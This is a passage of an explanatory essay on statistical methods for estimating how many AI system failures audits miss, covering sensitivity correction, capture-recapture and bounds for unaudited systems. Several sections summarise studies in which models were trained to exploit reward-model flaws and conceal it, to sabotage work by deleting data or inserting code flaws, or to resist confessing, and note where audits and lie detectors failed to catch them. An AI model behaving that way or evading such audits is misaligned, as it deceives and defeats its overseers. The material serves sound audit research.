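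In the example, auditors reported failures in 10 of 40 systems, so *q* is 0.25. If specificity is 1, meaning no false positives, and sensitivity is 0.5, the formula gives 0.25/0.5, or 50%. So about 20 of the 40 systems fail, including 10 of the 30 with no reported failure. If the 40 are typical of the market, about 100 of the 200 systems fail and 90 of those failures are hidden, compared with the naive estimate of 40.

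False positives lower the estimate. With a specificity of 0.9, it drops from 20 failing systems to 15. With a specificity of 0.75, it drops to zero, because auditors who wrongly report a quarter of sound systems would produce 10 reports from 40 sound systems. False positives distort the estimate most when the failure is rare, as with Amazon's scans of its training data, which a later section discusses.

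The correction also magnifies random error. Even if sensitivity is known to be exactly 0.5 and specificity is 1, a 95% interval for the number of failing systems among the 40 runs from 13 to 32, because auditors with an even chance of catching each failure will sometimes catch many more or many fewer than half. In practice nobody knows the sensitivity exactly, and a sensitivity of 0.3 instead of 0.5 would raise the estimate from 20 failing systems to 33.

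### Measuring sensitivity with planted failures

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to plant a known failure in a system and see whether auditors find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers commonly train language models using a reward model, which scores answers in place of human raters. The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and taught Claude about them through made-up documents. They then trained Claude to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. It also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had acquired a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly.

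Four teams that knew nothing of this then audited the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and they found the source of its behaviour after 1.5, 10 and 31 researcher-hours. The fourth team, which could only query the model, had not found the objective after more than 70 researcher-hours and had identified less than 15% of the related behaviours. Four teams and one model are too few to quantify sensitivity, especially as the teams differed in size and background. The fourth team's result still counts as a miss, because Marks and colleagues had confirmed that a team with only queries could in principle solve the problem.

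AuditBench, the set of 56 models described earlier, allows better estimates because the investigator is a program that can repeat the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this program 16 times on each model with each set of tools. They planted 14 behaviours by training models either on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or on documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Averaged across tools, the investigator's success rate was 51.3% on models trained on documents with the weaker method against confession, and 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger one.

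The estimate in the example varies widely across that range. If there are no false positives, 10 reported failures and a sensitivity of 51.3% imply about 20 failing systems out of 40. A sensitivity of 22.2% implies 45, more than the number audited, so the best estimate would be that all 40 fail.

These tests reveal little about specificity, because every model in them has something to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test at Anthropic that included sound models. The company trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or inserting flaws into code, and added two models without that training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per run of the audit. A researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to classify the models, and classified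 all five correctly. The agent's own summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the evidence was lost when it averaged over thousands of them, many of which showed milder misbehaviour.

Catching three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 37%. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, an audit with sensitivity *s* catches all three with probability *s*³, which exceeds 5% for any *s* above 0.37. Clearing two sound models out of two is compatible with a specificity as low as 22%. Treutlein and colleagues also say that their saboteurs were easy to catch, since nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing.

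### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

A sensitivity figure from planted failures is useful for real audits only if auditors find natural failures about as easily as planted ones. Researchers cannot check this directly, because they know only about the natural failures that someone has already found.

There are reasons to expect errors in both directions. Marks and colleagues trained their model to keep its secret, which may make it harder to audit than a model with a natural failure. But it may also have been easier to audit, because documents describing the invented flaws made up one in 10,000 of the texts in the main body of training data that the three successful teams received. A natural failure might not come from any such documents. Sheshadri and colleagues make a similar point about AuditBench. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small and recognisable part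 of its internals, whereas a failure that emerges gradually from ordinary training may be more spread out.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method used to plant a behavior in a model affects how easily it can be found. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they applied four tools that read or alter a model's internal activity. How easily the tools revealed a quirk still varied greatly with the training method, the quirk and the underlying model.

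Two training methods often made quirks harder to find. The first mixed the quirk into data that the developer had used in a late stage of the original training, which is closer to how a natural failure would arise. The second, distillation, trained a fresh model on the outputs of a model that already had the quirk. On this evidence, the usual planted failures are too easy to find, and sensitivity figures based on them are too high. But Szablewski and colleagues studied models with about a billion parameters, far smaller than commercial ones, and their main results do not cover auditors who can only talk to the model.

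In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when making decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The models' conversational ability had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and they scored 47% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. Damaged models were often harder to audit. Among 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, a tool that translates internal activity into words revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge.

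Wang and colleagues planted biases about patients' gender, age or race in medical models and had an AI auditor examine 163 of them. Models with a racial bias revealed more about it if they had kept more of their medical accuracy, while models with a gender bias revealed less if they had kept more of their conversational ability. The auditor also did best on the biases that models tended to mention in their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Still, the findings make it hard to treat sensitivity on planted failures as either an upper or a lower bound on sensitivity on natural ones. Anyone who uses such a figure in the Rogan-Gladen formula should try a wide range of values around it.

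### Repeat inspections and nuclear plants

Repeat inspection avoids this problem because it uses natural failures. A fresh team examines the same systems without seeing the original results. If it finds 12 failures and the original auditors had reported six of them, the original sensitivity was about 50%, provided that the two teams' chances of finding a given failure are unrelated. (The next section uses the same overlap to estimate how many failures both teams missed.)

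That condition often fails because some failures are easy for any auditor to find. Using only chat, AuditBench's investigator caught the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 attempts but deference to users in only 17 of 64. If the two failures are equally common, its sensitivity is 60%. But two independent runs would both catch most of the animal welfare cases, so an analyst who estimated sensitivity from the overlap between runs would get 79%. Repeat inspection therefore tends to overestimate sensitivity, which makes the corrected prevalence too low.

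Jonathan Feinstein, an economist, developed a method that needs neither planted failures nor repeat visits. In Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, the data are more than a thousand inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US safety regulator. An inspection record without violations could mean that the plant complied with the rules or that the inspector missed something. Feinstein's approach, known as detection-controlled estimation, uses a separate equation for each step. In its simplest form,

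probability of a violation = *F*(characteristics of the plant)

probability of detecting it, if present = *G*(characteristics of the inspector)

An inspector reports a violation with probability *F* × *G* and none with probability 1 − *F* × *G*. The analyst finds the *F* and *G* that make the whole record of inspections most likely. Feinstein mainly modelled the number of violations in each inspection period, and allowed for violations that persist from one inspection to the next.

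Only the product of *F* and *G* can be observed, and a high violation rate with poor detection can produce the same number of reports as a low violation rate with good detection. Separating the two requires factors that affect one equation and not the other. A plant's design may affect how often it breaks the rules, while the inspector's identity should affect only which violations are detected. If inspectors differ greatly in how much they report at similar plants, the difference must come from detection.

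Suppose two teams audit AI systems assigned to them at random. Team A reports failures in 30% of its systems and Team B in 15%, and neither reports false positives. Apart from chance, the two groups of systems have the same prevalence, so Team B is half as sensitive as Team A. Since Team A's sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, Team B's is at most 50% and the prevalence is at least 30%. These bounds require no planted failures. But the comparison cannot show whether Team A catches every failure, and if its sensitivity is only 60%, the prevalence is 50%. To estimate Team A's sensitivity, an analyst has to assume particular mathematical forms for *F* and *G*, and the answer can depend heavily on that choice. The method also fails if managers send their best inspectors to the worst plants, because the inspector's identity then carries information about the plant.

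Feinstein used the model to study how detection rates varied among inspectors and how undetected violations related to abnormal occurrences at the plants. The second relationship helps check the method, because an accident or malfunction can come to light even if no inspector noticed its cause. Applying the approach to AI would require records of many audits of comparable systems, including audits that found nothing, with each auditor named, but few such records are public.

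### What makes an audit more or less sensitive

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how three resources affect an audit's success: access to the inside of the model, the number of queries, and the size of the neural network that the auditor trains to analyse the results. It covers three tasks and finds that the most useful resource depends on the task.

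One task was to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differ between two groups of people. Extra queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's network was reasonably large, while extra access reduced it by at most 0.03. This makes sense because the difference is calculated from the model's outputs, which an auditor can observe by querying it.

Another task was to detect a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Auditors did substantially better when they saw more of the model's internal layers. An outside auditor with a large budget but no internal access could therefore be unable to detect this kind of cheating.

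For the remaining task, detecting lies told by four large language models, Goyal and colleagues measured success as the probability that the auditor's network ranks a random lie above a random honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The network scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to internal layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to a single internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. Access to further layers added very little on average. A higher score generally means an auditor can catch more lies for the same number of false alarms, but it is not a sensitivity, which also depends on how many false alarms the auditor will accept.

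All of those results are for the type of lie the network was trained on, in which a system prompt told the model to deceive. With full access and the most data, the average score was 0.99 on that type but fell to 0.67 on types the network had not seen. On one of these, in which a model answers differently under pressure than under neutral conditions, the scores for two of the language models were 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More training data sometimes made these scores slightly worse, perhaps because the network overfitted to the original type. An auditor who measured sensitivity on instructed lies and assumed the same sensitivity for other lies would badly underestimate how many they had missed.

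Sensitivity can also depend on how many failures a system has. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) planted one, three, five or nine security flaws in files of code and asked five language models to list the types of flaw in each. In files written in C, Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the flaws when there was one per file, 62% when there were three, 54% with five and 46% with nine. GPT-4o-mini's share fell from 90% to 30%. The models almost never reported a flaw that the researchers had not planted.

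Counts of findings therefore understate how much worse the worst files are than the rest. Llama reported about 4.2 flaws in a file with nine and 0.94 in a file with one, a ratio of 4.4 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Dividing by the 94% sensitivity measured on files with one flaw would raise the estimate for the file with nine only from 4.2 to 4.4.

Some of the decline may come from how the flaws were planted. Another language model inserted them, and if it failed to insert all nine, the models under test lost marks for missing flaws that were not there. The decline also did not appear in every case. In Python files, Llama found 51% of the flaws when there was one per file, 40% when there were three and 59% when there were nine. The models tested are also old by the standards of late 2026. To correct for this effect, an auditor would have to measure it with the same tool and kind of code, using files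 that contain different numbers of flaws.

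## Can several incomplete searches show how much all of them missed?

When two teams search the same AI system for failures, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many failures both teams missed. The smaller the overlap relative to the lists, the more failures probably remain to be found. This method is called capture-recapture, after the ecological practice of marking one catch of animals and counting how many of them turn up in the next. The arithmetic is simple, but it gives the right answer only if the searches were unrelated to each other, and we can't tell that from the lists alone.

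### Two searches

Suppose one team finds 30 failures and another finds 24, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the 30 failures on the first team's list, or 40%. If it was just as good at finding failures that are not on that list, then its 24 findings are 40% of all the failures in the system, and the total is 24/0.4, or 60. In symbols, if the lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ failures and share *m*, then *m*/*n*₁ = *n*₂/*N*, so

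*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Statisticians call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. Between them the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different failures, so they missed an estimated 18.

When estimating what share of bugs one search catches, it is easy to divide the overlap by the wrong list's total. Microsoft's blog post *Estimating Hidden Bug Count*, which derives the same formula, gives an example in which a company finds 40 bugs and outsiders report 20, with 4 in common. The post calculates the outsiders' catch rate as 4 out of 20, or 20%, and estimates a total of 100 bugs. But the outsiders found 4 of the company's 40 bugs, or 10%, so the total should be 200, which is also what the post's own formula gives.

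The formula tends to overshoot in small samples, and it gives no answer if the lists have nothing in common. Douglas Chapman's correction from 1951 deals with both problems:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

For the two teams, this gives 31 × 25 / 13 − 1, or about 59. The usual 95% interval runs from 42 to 75, so the teams may have missed anywhere from no failures to more than 30. The estimate is even less stable when the overlap is small. If the lists had only three failures in common, the original formula would give 240, and one more match would lower that to 180.

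The estimate also covers only failures the teams had some chance of finding. Microsoft's post points out that nobody could have counted the bugs behind a certain kind of web attack before someone invented the attack.

### Adding a third search

A third team can show that the first two were not independent. Suppose it uses different methods and finds 40 failures, 21 of the 42 already known and 19 new ones. The earlier estimate of 18 missed failures was too low, because the third team alone found 19. Since it found half of the known failures, it may also have found half of those the first two teams missed. If so, the system has 80 failures, and 19 are still hidden.

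Log-linear models make this reasoning general. They sort failures by which teams found them, which with three teams gives seven groups that the analyst can count and an eighth, the failures that every team missed, that the analyst has to estimate. Let *a*, *b* and *c* equal 1 if teams A, B and C found a failure and 0 if they did not. The expected number of failures in each group, μ, is given by

log μ = β₀ + β₁*a* + β₂*b* + β₃*c* + β₄*ab* + β₅*ac* + β₆*bc*

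The coefficients β₁ to β₃ reflect how much each team finds, and β₄ to β₆ reflect how much more or less each pair overlaps than chance would produce. Seven counts are enough to determine the seven coefficients. For failures that nobody found, *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero, so their expected number is e raised to the power β₀. This works out as

missed by all = (*n*₁₁₁ × *n*₁₀₀ × *n*₀₁₀ × *n*₀₀₁) / (*n*₁₁₀ × *n*₁₀₁ × *n*₀₁₁)

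where *n*₁₁₀, for example, is the number of failures that A and B found and C did not. If team C found half of the failures in every group in the example, the formula gives (6 × 9 × 6 × 19) / (6 × 9 × 6), which is 19 again.

The model allows any two teams' findings to depend on each other, but it has no term for all three together. The analyst therefore has to assume that A's and B's findings are as strongly related among the failures C missed as among those C found.

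### Failures found only once

Often the evidence comes from one long series of tests rather than from separate teams, and some types of failure recur while others appear only once. If most types have appeared only once, many more probably haven't been found yet. Under the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, the probability that the next finding is of a new type is roughly the share of findings so far whose type has appeared exactly once.

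For example, imagine that tests of a system produce 200 failures of 50 types, with 20 types appearing once and 10 appearing twice. The Good-Turing estimate is 20/200, so about one in ten of the next failures should be of a new type. To estimate how many types remain, an analyst can use a lower bound that Anne Chao published in 1984. With *f*₁ types seen once and *f*₂ seen twice, the number of unseen types is at least about

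*f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂)

Here that is 400/20, or 20, for a total of at least 70 types. The total is about right if all types are equally common, but too low if some are much rarer than others, because very rare types hardly affect *f*₁ or *f*₂.

The Good-Turing estimate is the safer of the two. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses it to study facts that rarely appear in training data, cites a guarantee that the estimate's margin of error shrinks as the sample grows, even if some types are more common than others. No estimate of the number of types can have a similar guarantee, because a system could have thousands of possible failures that are each too rare to appear in any realistic test.

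A developer could use the estimate to decide when to stop testing, but checking it repeatedly and stopping at the first good result tends to end testing too early. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) devised an upper limit on the chance of a new type of failure that stays valid however often the developer checks it. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified failures and the researchers had grouped them into 538 categories. They treated these sessions as the whole of real use so that they could calculate the true chance that the next session would contain a new type of failure, which fell from about 15% to below 10% as testing went on. The limit stayed above the true chance throughout testing in 97.3% of 1,000 trials, against a target of 95%.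 The limit took about 3,000 sessions on average to fall below 10%.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a new type of failure. At most 1,033 of the sessions contained failures, so the 538 categories averaged fewer than two failing sessions each. Broader categories would have made testing look more complete. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes the same effect in text sampled from language models, where sorting by wording counts paraphrases as separate items and so exaggerates how much is new. Li and colleagues also warn that their limit does not account for how severe the failures are.

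### How the two-list estimate goes wrong

The two-list formula requires a closed population, meaning that both teams search the same set of failures. A developer who fixes the first team's findings before the second team starts makes any overlap impossible. In that case an analyst can use the rate at which findings decline. If two searches of equal effort each find the same fraction of what is there, and the developer fixes the first *n*₁ findings before the second search finds *n*₂, the original number of failures was

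*N* = *n*₁² / (*n*₁ − *n*₂)

*The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, a post by Aggarwal and Singh for the security company HackerOne, gives the example of one team that finds 80 flaws and another that finds 60 after those are fixed. If the teams are equally good at finding flaws, the drop of a quarter means that the first team found a quarter of the flaws, so there were originally 320. But if the second team were slightly better and found 70, the estimate would double to 640. The method also cannot account for new failures that the developer introduces along with the fixes.

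The analyst must also match findings correctly. Two auditors may describe the same failure in different words, and failing to recognise two of the 12 matches in the example would raise the estimate from 60 to 72. Treating two different failures as one lowers the estimate. False positives raise it, because a mistake by one team is unlikely to appear on the other team's list.

In *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of false positives in an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They had a complete record of where parts of the proof used parts from other files, and they compared it with the results of a simple text search. Only 81.8% of the search's findings were real, and the two-list estimate was 1.22 times the true number, which is 1/0.818. A better search found nearly three times as many of the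 real uses, but 12.6% of its findings were wrong, and the estimate was still 1.14 times the true number. When one list is complete, the size of the error depends only on the share of false positives in the other list, however thorough that other search is.

The formula also requires every failure to have an equal chance of being found. Suppose a system has 40 easy failures, of which each team finds 60%, and 60 hard ones, of which each finds 10%. Each team then finds 24 easy failures and 6 hard ones. On average, two teams' lists share about 15 failures, nearly all of them easy, so the formula gives 30 × 30 / 15 = 60 failures instead of 100. The same problem makes repeat inspections overestimate sensitivity. The error disappears if even one team finds easy and hard failures equally often. If the second team found 30% of each kind, the lists would share about 9 failures, and the formula would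 give the correct total, 30 × 30 / 9 = 100.

Finally, the searches must be independent. Auditors who use the same tools, the same checklist or the same language model to search will tend to find the same failures, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. If auditors divide up the work, their lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high. A bounty that pays only the first person to report a flaw could also have this effect, because it encourages researchers to look where others have not. In AI auditing, shared methods are probably the more common problem, so a two-list estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

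### Why the lists cannot reveal their own dependence

Statisticians often measure dependence with an odds ratio. In the example with 60 failures, the first team found 30, of which the second team found 12 and missed 18, so the odds that the second team found one of them were 12 to 18. Among the failures that the first team missed, the second team found 12 and missed an unknown number *x*, so the odds were 12 to *x*. The odds ratio is (12/18) / (12/*x*), or *x*/18. It follows that

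failures missed by both = 18 × odds ratio

An odds ratio of 1 means that the teams were independent and missed 18 failures. A ratio of 2 means they missed 36, and a ratio of 3 means they missed 54. All three ratios fit the two lists perfectly, because the lists contain no information about *x*.

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that every capture-recapture estimate needs an assumption about how the missed cases relate to the recorded ones, however many lists it uses. No amount of data can test that assumption, and two models can fit the lists equally well but give very different totals.

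Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues use the example of the war in Kosovo in 1999, for which researchers had four lists that together recorded 4,400 civilian deaths. Three of the lists came from interviews with refugees and one from exhumations. If the lists of the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch were independent of each other, the estimate is about 9,700 deaths. A log-linear model that leaves out only the interaction among all four lists gives about 16,900. The data cannot show which assumption is right, so Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues chose between them by looking at how the organisations worked. They prefer the lower figure because both organisations had interviewed people in similar places and neither had tried to include or avoid witnesses who had spoken to another project. They also argue that nobody should publish an estimate from a set of lists for which no assumption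 is defensible.

If an analyst knows why some failures are easier to find, one partial remedy is to make a separate estimate for each group. In the example with 40 easy and 60 hard failures, the formula gives 24 × 24 / 14.4 = 40 for the easy ones and 6 × 6 / 0.6 = 60 for the hard ones, for a correct total of 100. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) develops this idea for large sets of recorded characteristics. The lists then need to be independent only among cases with the same characteristics, although the data cannot confirm that they are.

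The other remedy is to put bounds on the dependence. An analyst who believes the odds ratio between the two teams lies between 1 and 2 can report that the teams missed between 18 and 36 failures, before allowing for chance. For Kosovo, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues thought any dependence was probably positive, because Human Rights Watch had chosen where to interview partly based on refugees' reports. They calculated that if the odds of being on the Bar Association's list were 30% lower for deaths missing from the Human Rights Watch list, the total would be about 12,900 instead of 9,700.

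### Counting the actions that no log recorded

Auditors usually start from an AI agent's logs, which are lists too. There are good ways to prove that nobody has altered a log, but they don't detect actions that were never logged. If one trusted counter numbers every action, the auditor can read the total from the last number. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, studied what to do without such a counter.

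Theodoro replayed recorded sessions of AI agents, with 316 to 353 actions in each run, and kept a complete ledger that the estimation method could not access. Two of the three imperfect records were telemetry logs, one from the programs that sent the agents' requests and one from the services that received them. The third was the end state, meaning what the agents left in their environment, such as changed files and sent messages. For 15 to 45 seconds of each run, Theodoro shut down the components that forwarded the two logs. With these outages, an average of about 7% of a run's actions appeared in none of the three records.

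Because the same outage hit both telemetry logs, the method treats them as one list and the end state as the other. The estimate of missing actions is then

(in the end state only) × (in telemetry only) / (in both)

This is the same two-list formula, which suits this case because the lists are incomplete for different reasons. Telemetry is missing whatever happened during the outage, and the end state doesn't show actions that the agent later overwrote or undid, about two-fifths of the total.

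The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs, and the estimate was typically off by about four actions. Theodoro planned 300 runs but set 23 aside, mostly because of timing errors linked to sleep or a low battery in the laptop's power log. Counting those 23 as failures gives 269 of 300, below the standard Theodoro set in advance. That seems too harsh, because 20 of the 23 runs left a full record, and the interval contained the true number in 19 of them.

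Without the end state, the method used only the overlap between the two telemetry logs and failed almost completely. Its interval contained the true number in 10 of the same 277 runs, and its estimate was on average 54 actions too low. The two logs had lost many of the same actions, so their remaining records overlapped heavily, which made the logs look far more complete than they were.

Theodoro also simulated other kinds of loss to see when the full method would fail. The most worrying kind depended on the action. When telemetry lost a fifth more of the actions that the end state could not show, the interval contained the truth only 19% of the time, yet it was hardly any wider than before, so an auditor would have had no reason to doubt it. When 12 actions in a row were lost, as might happen in an outage, the interval contained the truth 56% of the time, though widening it could fix that.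 Matching records by what an action did, instead of by an exact identifier, lowered the rate from about 95% to 89% in one simulated workplace and 40% in another.

An auditor therefore has to study how the logging works before trusting the count, for example whether every route an agent can take is covered by at least two logs, and whether a single breakdown could affect all of them. Bounds on the dependence between the lists also help. The odds ratio that would have made the estimate exactly right was between 0.83 and 1.29 in half of the runs. If Theodoro assumed only that it was between 1 and 1.5, the interval contained the true count in 271 of the 277 runs but was about a quarter wider. This was one experimental set-up with two lists chosen to complement each other, and dependence could be much stronger between two audits that use similar methods.

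### Software flaws

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since at least 1992, when Stephen Eick and colleagues treated each inspector's findings as a separate catch. According to Takamatsu and colleagues, Eick's team applied the method to 13 reviews of requirements and designs, but nobody knew the true number of defects. To compare the estimates with a known total, later researchers put between 15 and 29 defects into each of four documents and asked professionals to inspect the documents. Like any planted failures, these defects may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

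More recent work uses language models in place of the inspectors. Theodoro cites one project that estimates how complete AI security audits are by treating each way of examining the code as a separate search. Another used several language models as judges to count labelling errors. Its intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a raw count.

In 2015 the security expert Dan Geer proposed using capture-recapture to estimate how many vulnerabilities software contains, because the number affects whether they are worth looking for. Fixing one vulnerability is real progress in a program that has six, but makes almost no difference in one that has 6,000. Aggarwal and Singh argue that AI has now shown vulnerabilities to be dense. In their hypothetical example, an AI system finds 800 flaws and, after those are fixed, another 720. The formula for declining catches gives a total of 8,000 flaws,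 compared with 320 for the example's human teams. These invented numbers are not evidence of how many flaws real software has, but they illustrate that a capture-recapture estimate describes the flaws that a particular kind of searcher can find. A better searcher may be drawing from a larger population.

Real evidence comes from rediscovery, when someone independently finds a vulnerability that another person has kept secret. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's role in vulnerability research, cites an estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities each year. At that rate, half would still be secret after almost 12 years. If outsiders find the same share of all undisclosed vulnerabilities, there are about 17 or 18 times as many as they find in a year.

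That multiple is probably too high, since people who stockpile vulnerabilities have good reason to prefer ones that others are unlikely to find. Programmers also keep adding new code, so the population is not closed. Lbath and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether finding vulnerabilities leaves fewer to find. One study found no clear decline in mature software, while another found a decline in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. The 5.7% figure also predates the AI tools that helped double disclosures in 2026. If many people now run similar models on the same code, rediscovery should be more common, and a higher rate could reflect similar searches rather than fewer remaining vulnerabilities.

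### AI incident databases

Several public databases collect reports of harm from AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reported 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) and 9,218 in the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate, which would use the overlap between these databases to estimate how many incidents all of them missed, and there are good reasons not to make one.

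The main one is that both databases rely on the news. Volunteers send articles to the AIID, while the OECD's monitor takes groups of articles from a news service and uses language models to classify them. Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases' sources overlap substantially. A third large collection, AIAAIC, also consists of incidents from the news media, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026). An incident that no journalist covers has almost no chance of entering any of the three, so at best their overlap could show how many *reported* incidents all three missed. Theodoro's two telemetry logs have the same problem.

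Incidents also differ greatly in their chances of being reported. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to capture a shocking reply from an American chatbot that goes viral. But if a credit-scoring system in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes, they note that victims may be unable to sue and journalists may not notice. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, likewise warns that media coverage is skewed towards large, English-speaking companies. Both problems would make an estimate too low.

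Matching also creates errors in the other direction. The OECD's monitor may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate incidents, although coverage of a serious incident can continue for years. The databases also define incidents differently, and a single entry can represent one victim or thousands. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for 2025 conversations in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, they found 12 entries representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. They use the databases only to set a minimum for the amount of harm, which requires much weaker assumptions.

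Removing duplicates carefully is not enough to estimate what all the searches missed. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 602 candidate reports about AI agents from 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. They caution that the duplicates cannot show how many events nobody disclosed or found, because the sources overlap and are not random samples.

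Official registers of government AI systems have a related problem, although they list systems rather than failures. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) compares national registers with a European collection called PSTW. For France, 17 systems appear in both, out of about 120 in the French register and 80 in PSTW. The two-list formula would give a total of 120 × 80 / 17, or about 565 systems, of which the two sources together list 183. But the Norwegian data suggest that some systems are much more likely to be listed than others. Among Norwegian systems in PSTW, 69% of those also in the national register are pilot projects, compared with 35% of the rest. If pilots are also more likely to enter PSTW, the formula will underestimate the total. And if the two French lists define an AI system differently, part of the mismatch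 between them comes from the definitions rather than from missed systems.

A better estimate of missed incidents would need a list that does not depend on journalists. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving certain AI systems to the authorities, and officials could compare those reports with the news databases. Dramatic incidents would still be more likely to appear on both lists, so the estimate would probably be too low, but it would include some incidents that never made the news. Outsiders could not do the comparison because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, the law does not require the authorities to publish the reports or even to collect them in one place.

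## What can be concluded if the audited systems are not typical?

Correcting for missed failures improves the estimate for the audited systems but provides no information about the rest. The earlier estimate of 100 failing systems out of 200 assumed that the 40 audited systems, about 20 of which fail, are typical of the market. That is doubtful, given how systems come to be audited. An analyst can drop the assumption, replace it with a weaker one, or model how auditors choose systems. Assuming less leaves a wider range of possible answers.

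### Assuming nothing about the unaudited systems

The economist Charles Manski showed in 1989 what incomplete data can reveal if nobody knows why some outcomes are missing. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives the result from a basic rule of probability. Applied to audits, the rule is

overall failure rate = (rate among audited × share audited) + (rate among unaudited × share unaudited)

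In the example, the overall failure rate is 0.5 × 0.2 plus 0.8 times the unknown failure rate of the unaudited systems. That unknown rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate is between 10% and 90%, or 20 to 180 of the 200 systems.

These bounds are 80 percentage points wide, which is the share of systems that nobody audited. If the market had 20,000 systems and auditors examined 4,000, the bounds would be just as wide. A larger sample reduces random error, but the bounds narrow only if auditors cover a larger share of the market.

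The bounds also assume that exactly 20 of the 40 audited systems fail. The 95% interval for that number ran from 13 to 32, which widens the range for the whole market to between 13 and 192. If nobody knows the audits' sensitivity, the range is 10 to 200, because all 30 systems with clean audits might fail too.

Weighting systems by use can narrow the bounds a great deal without further assumptions. If the 40 audited systems account for 90% of all use, and the 20 that fail account for 45%, then between 45% and 55% of use takes place on failing systems. An analyst with good usage data could therefore estimate the public's exposure fairly precisely, even if most systems have not been audited.

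### Modest assumptions

An analyst often has some idea of how the unaudited systems differ. If developers mostly volunteer their better products for audit, it may be reasonable to assume that unaudited systems fail at least as often as audited ones. Then at least 80 of the 160 unaudited systems fail, and the total number of failures is between 100 and 180. If complaints trigger most audits, it is more natural to assume that unaudited systems fail at most as often as audited ones, and the total is between 20 and 100.

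When systems were audited for different reasons, the results can give both a lower and an upper limit on the number of failures. Suppose that, after correcting for sensitivity, 10 of the 25 systems whose developers invited audits fail (40%), as do 10 of the other 15, which were audited because of complaints (67%). If the unaudited systems fail at least as often as the first group and at most as often as the second, between 64 and 107 of them fail. Adding the 20 failing systems among those audited gives a total of between 84 and 127. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, obscure systems may be safer than the first group because they are simple and have little that can fail.

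An analyst could also assume a limit on the difference between the two failure rates without assuming which is higher. If the rate among unaudited systems is within 20 percentage points of the rate among audited ones, the total is between 68 and 132. Stronger assumptions make the inference less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

### How strong is the selection?

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found an exact formula for the error that selection causes. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that for any sample, however someone collected it,

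sample average − true average = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome with true rate *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The term ρ, which Meng calls the *data defect correlation*, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and having the outcome. For audits, it is positive if failing systems are more likely to be audited and negative if they are less likely.

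With 40 of 200 systems audited, *f* is 0.2 and the square root is exactly 2. If ρ is 0.2, the formula becomes

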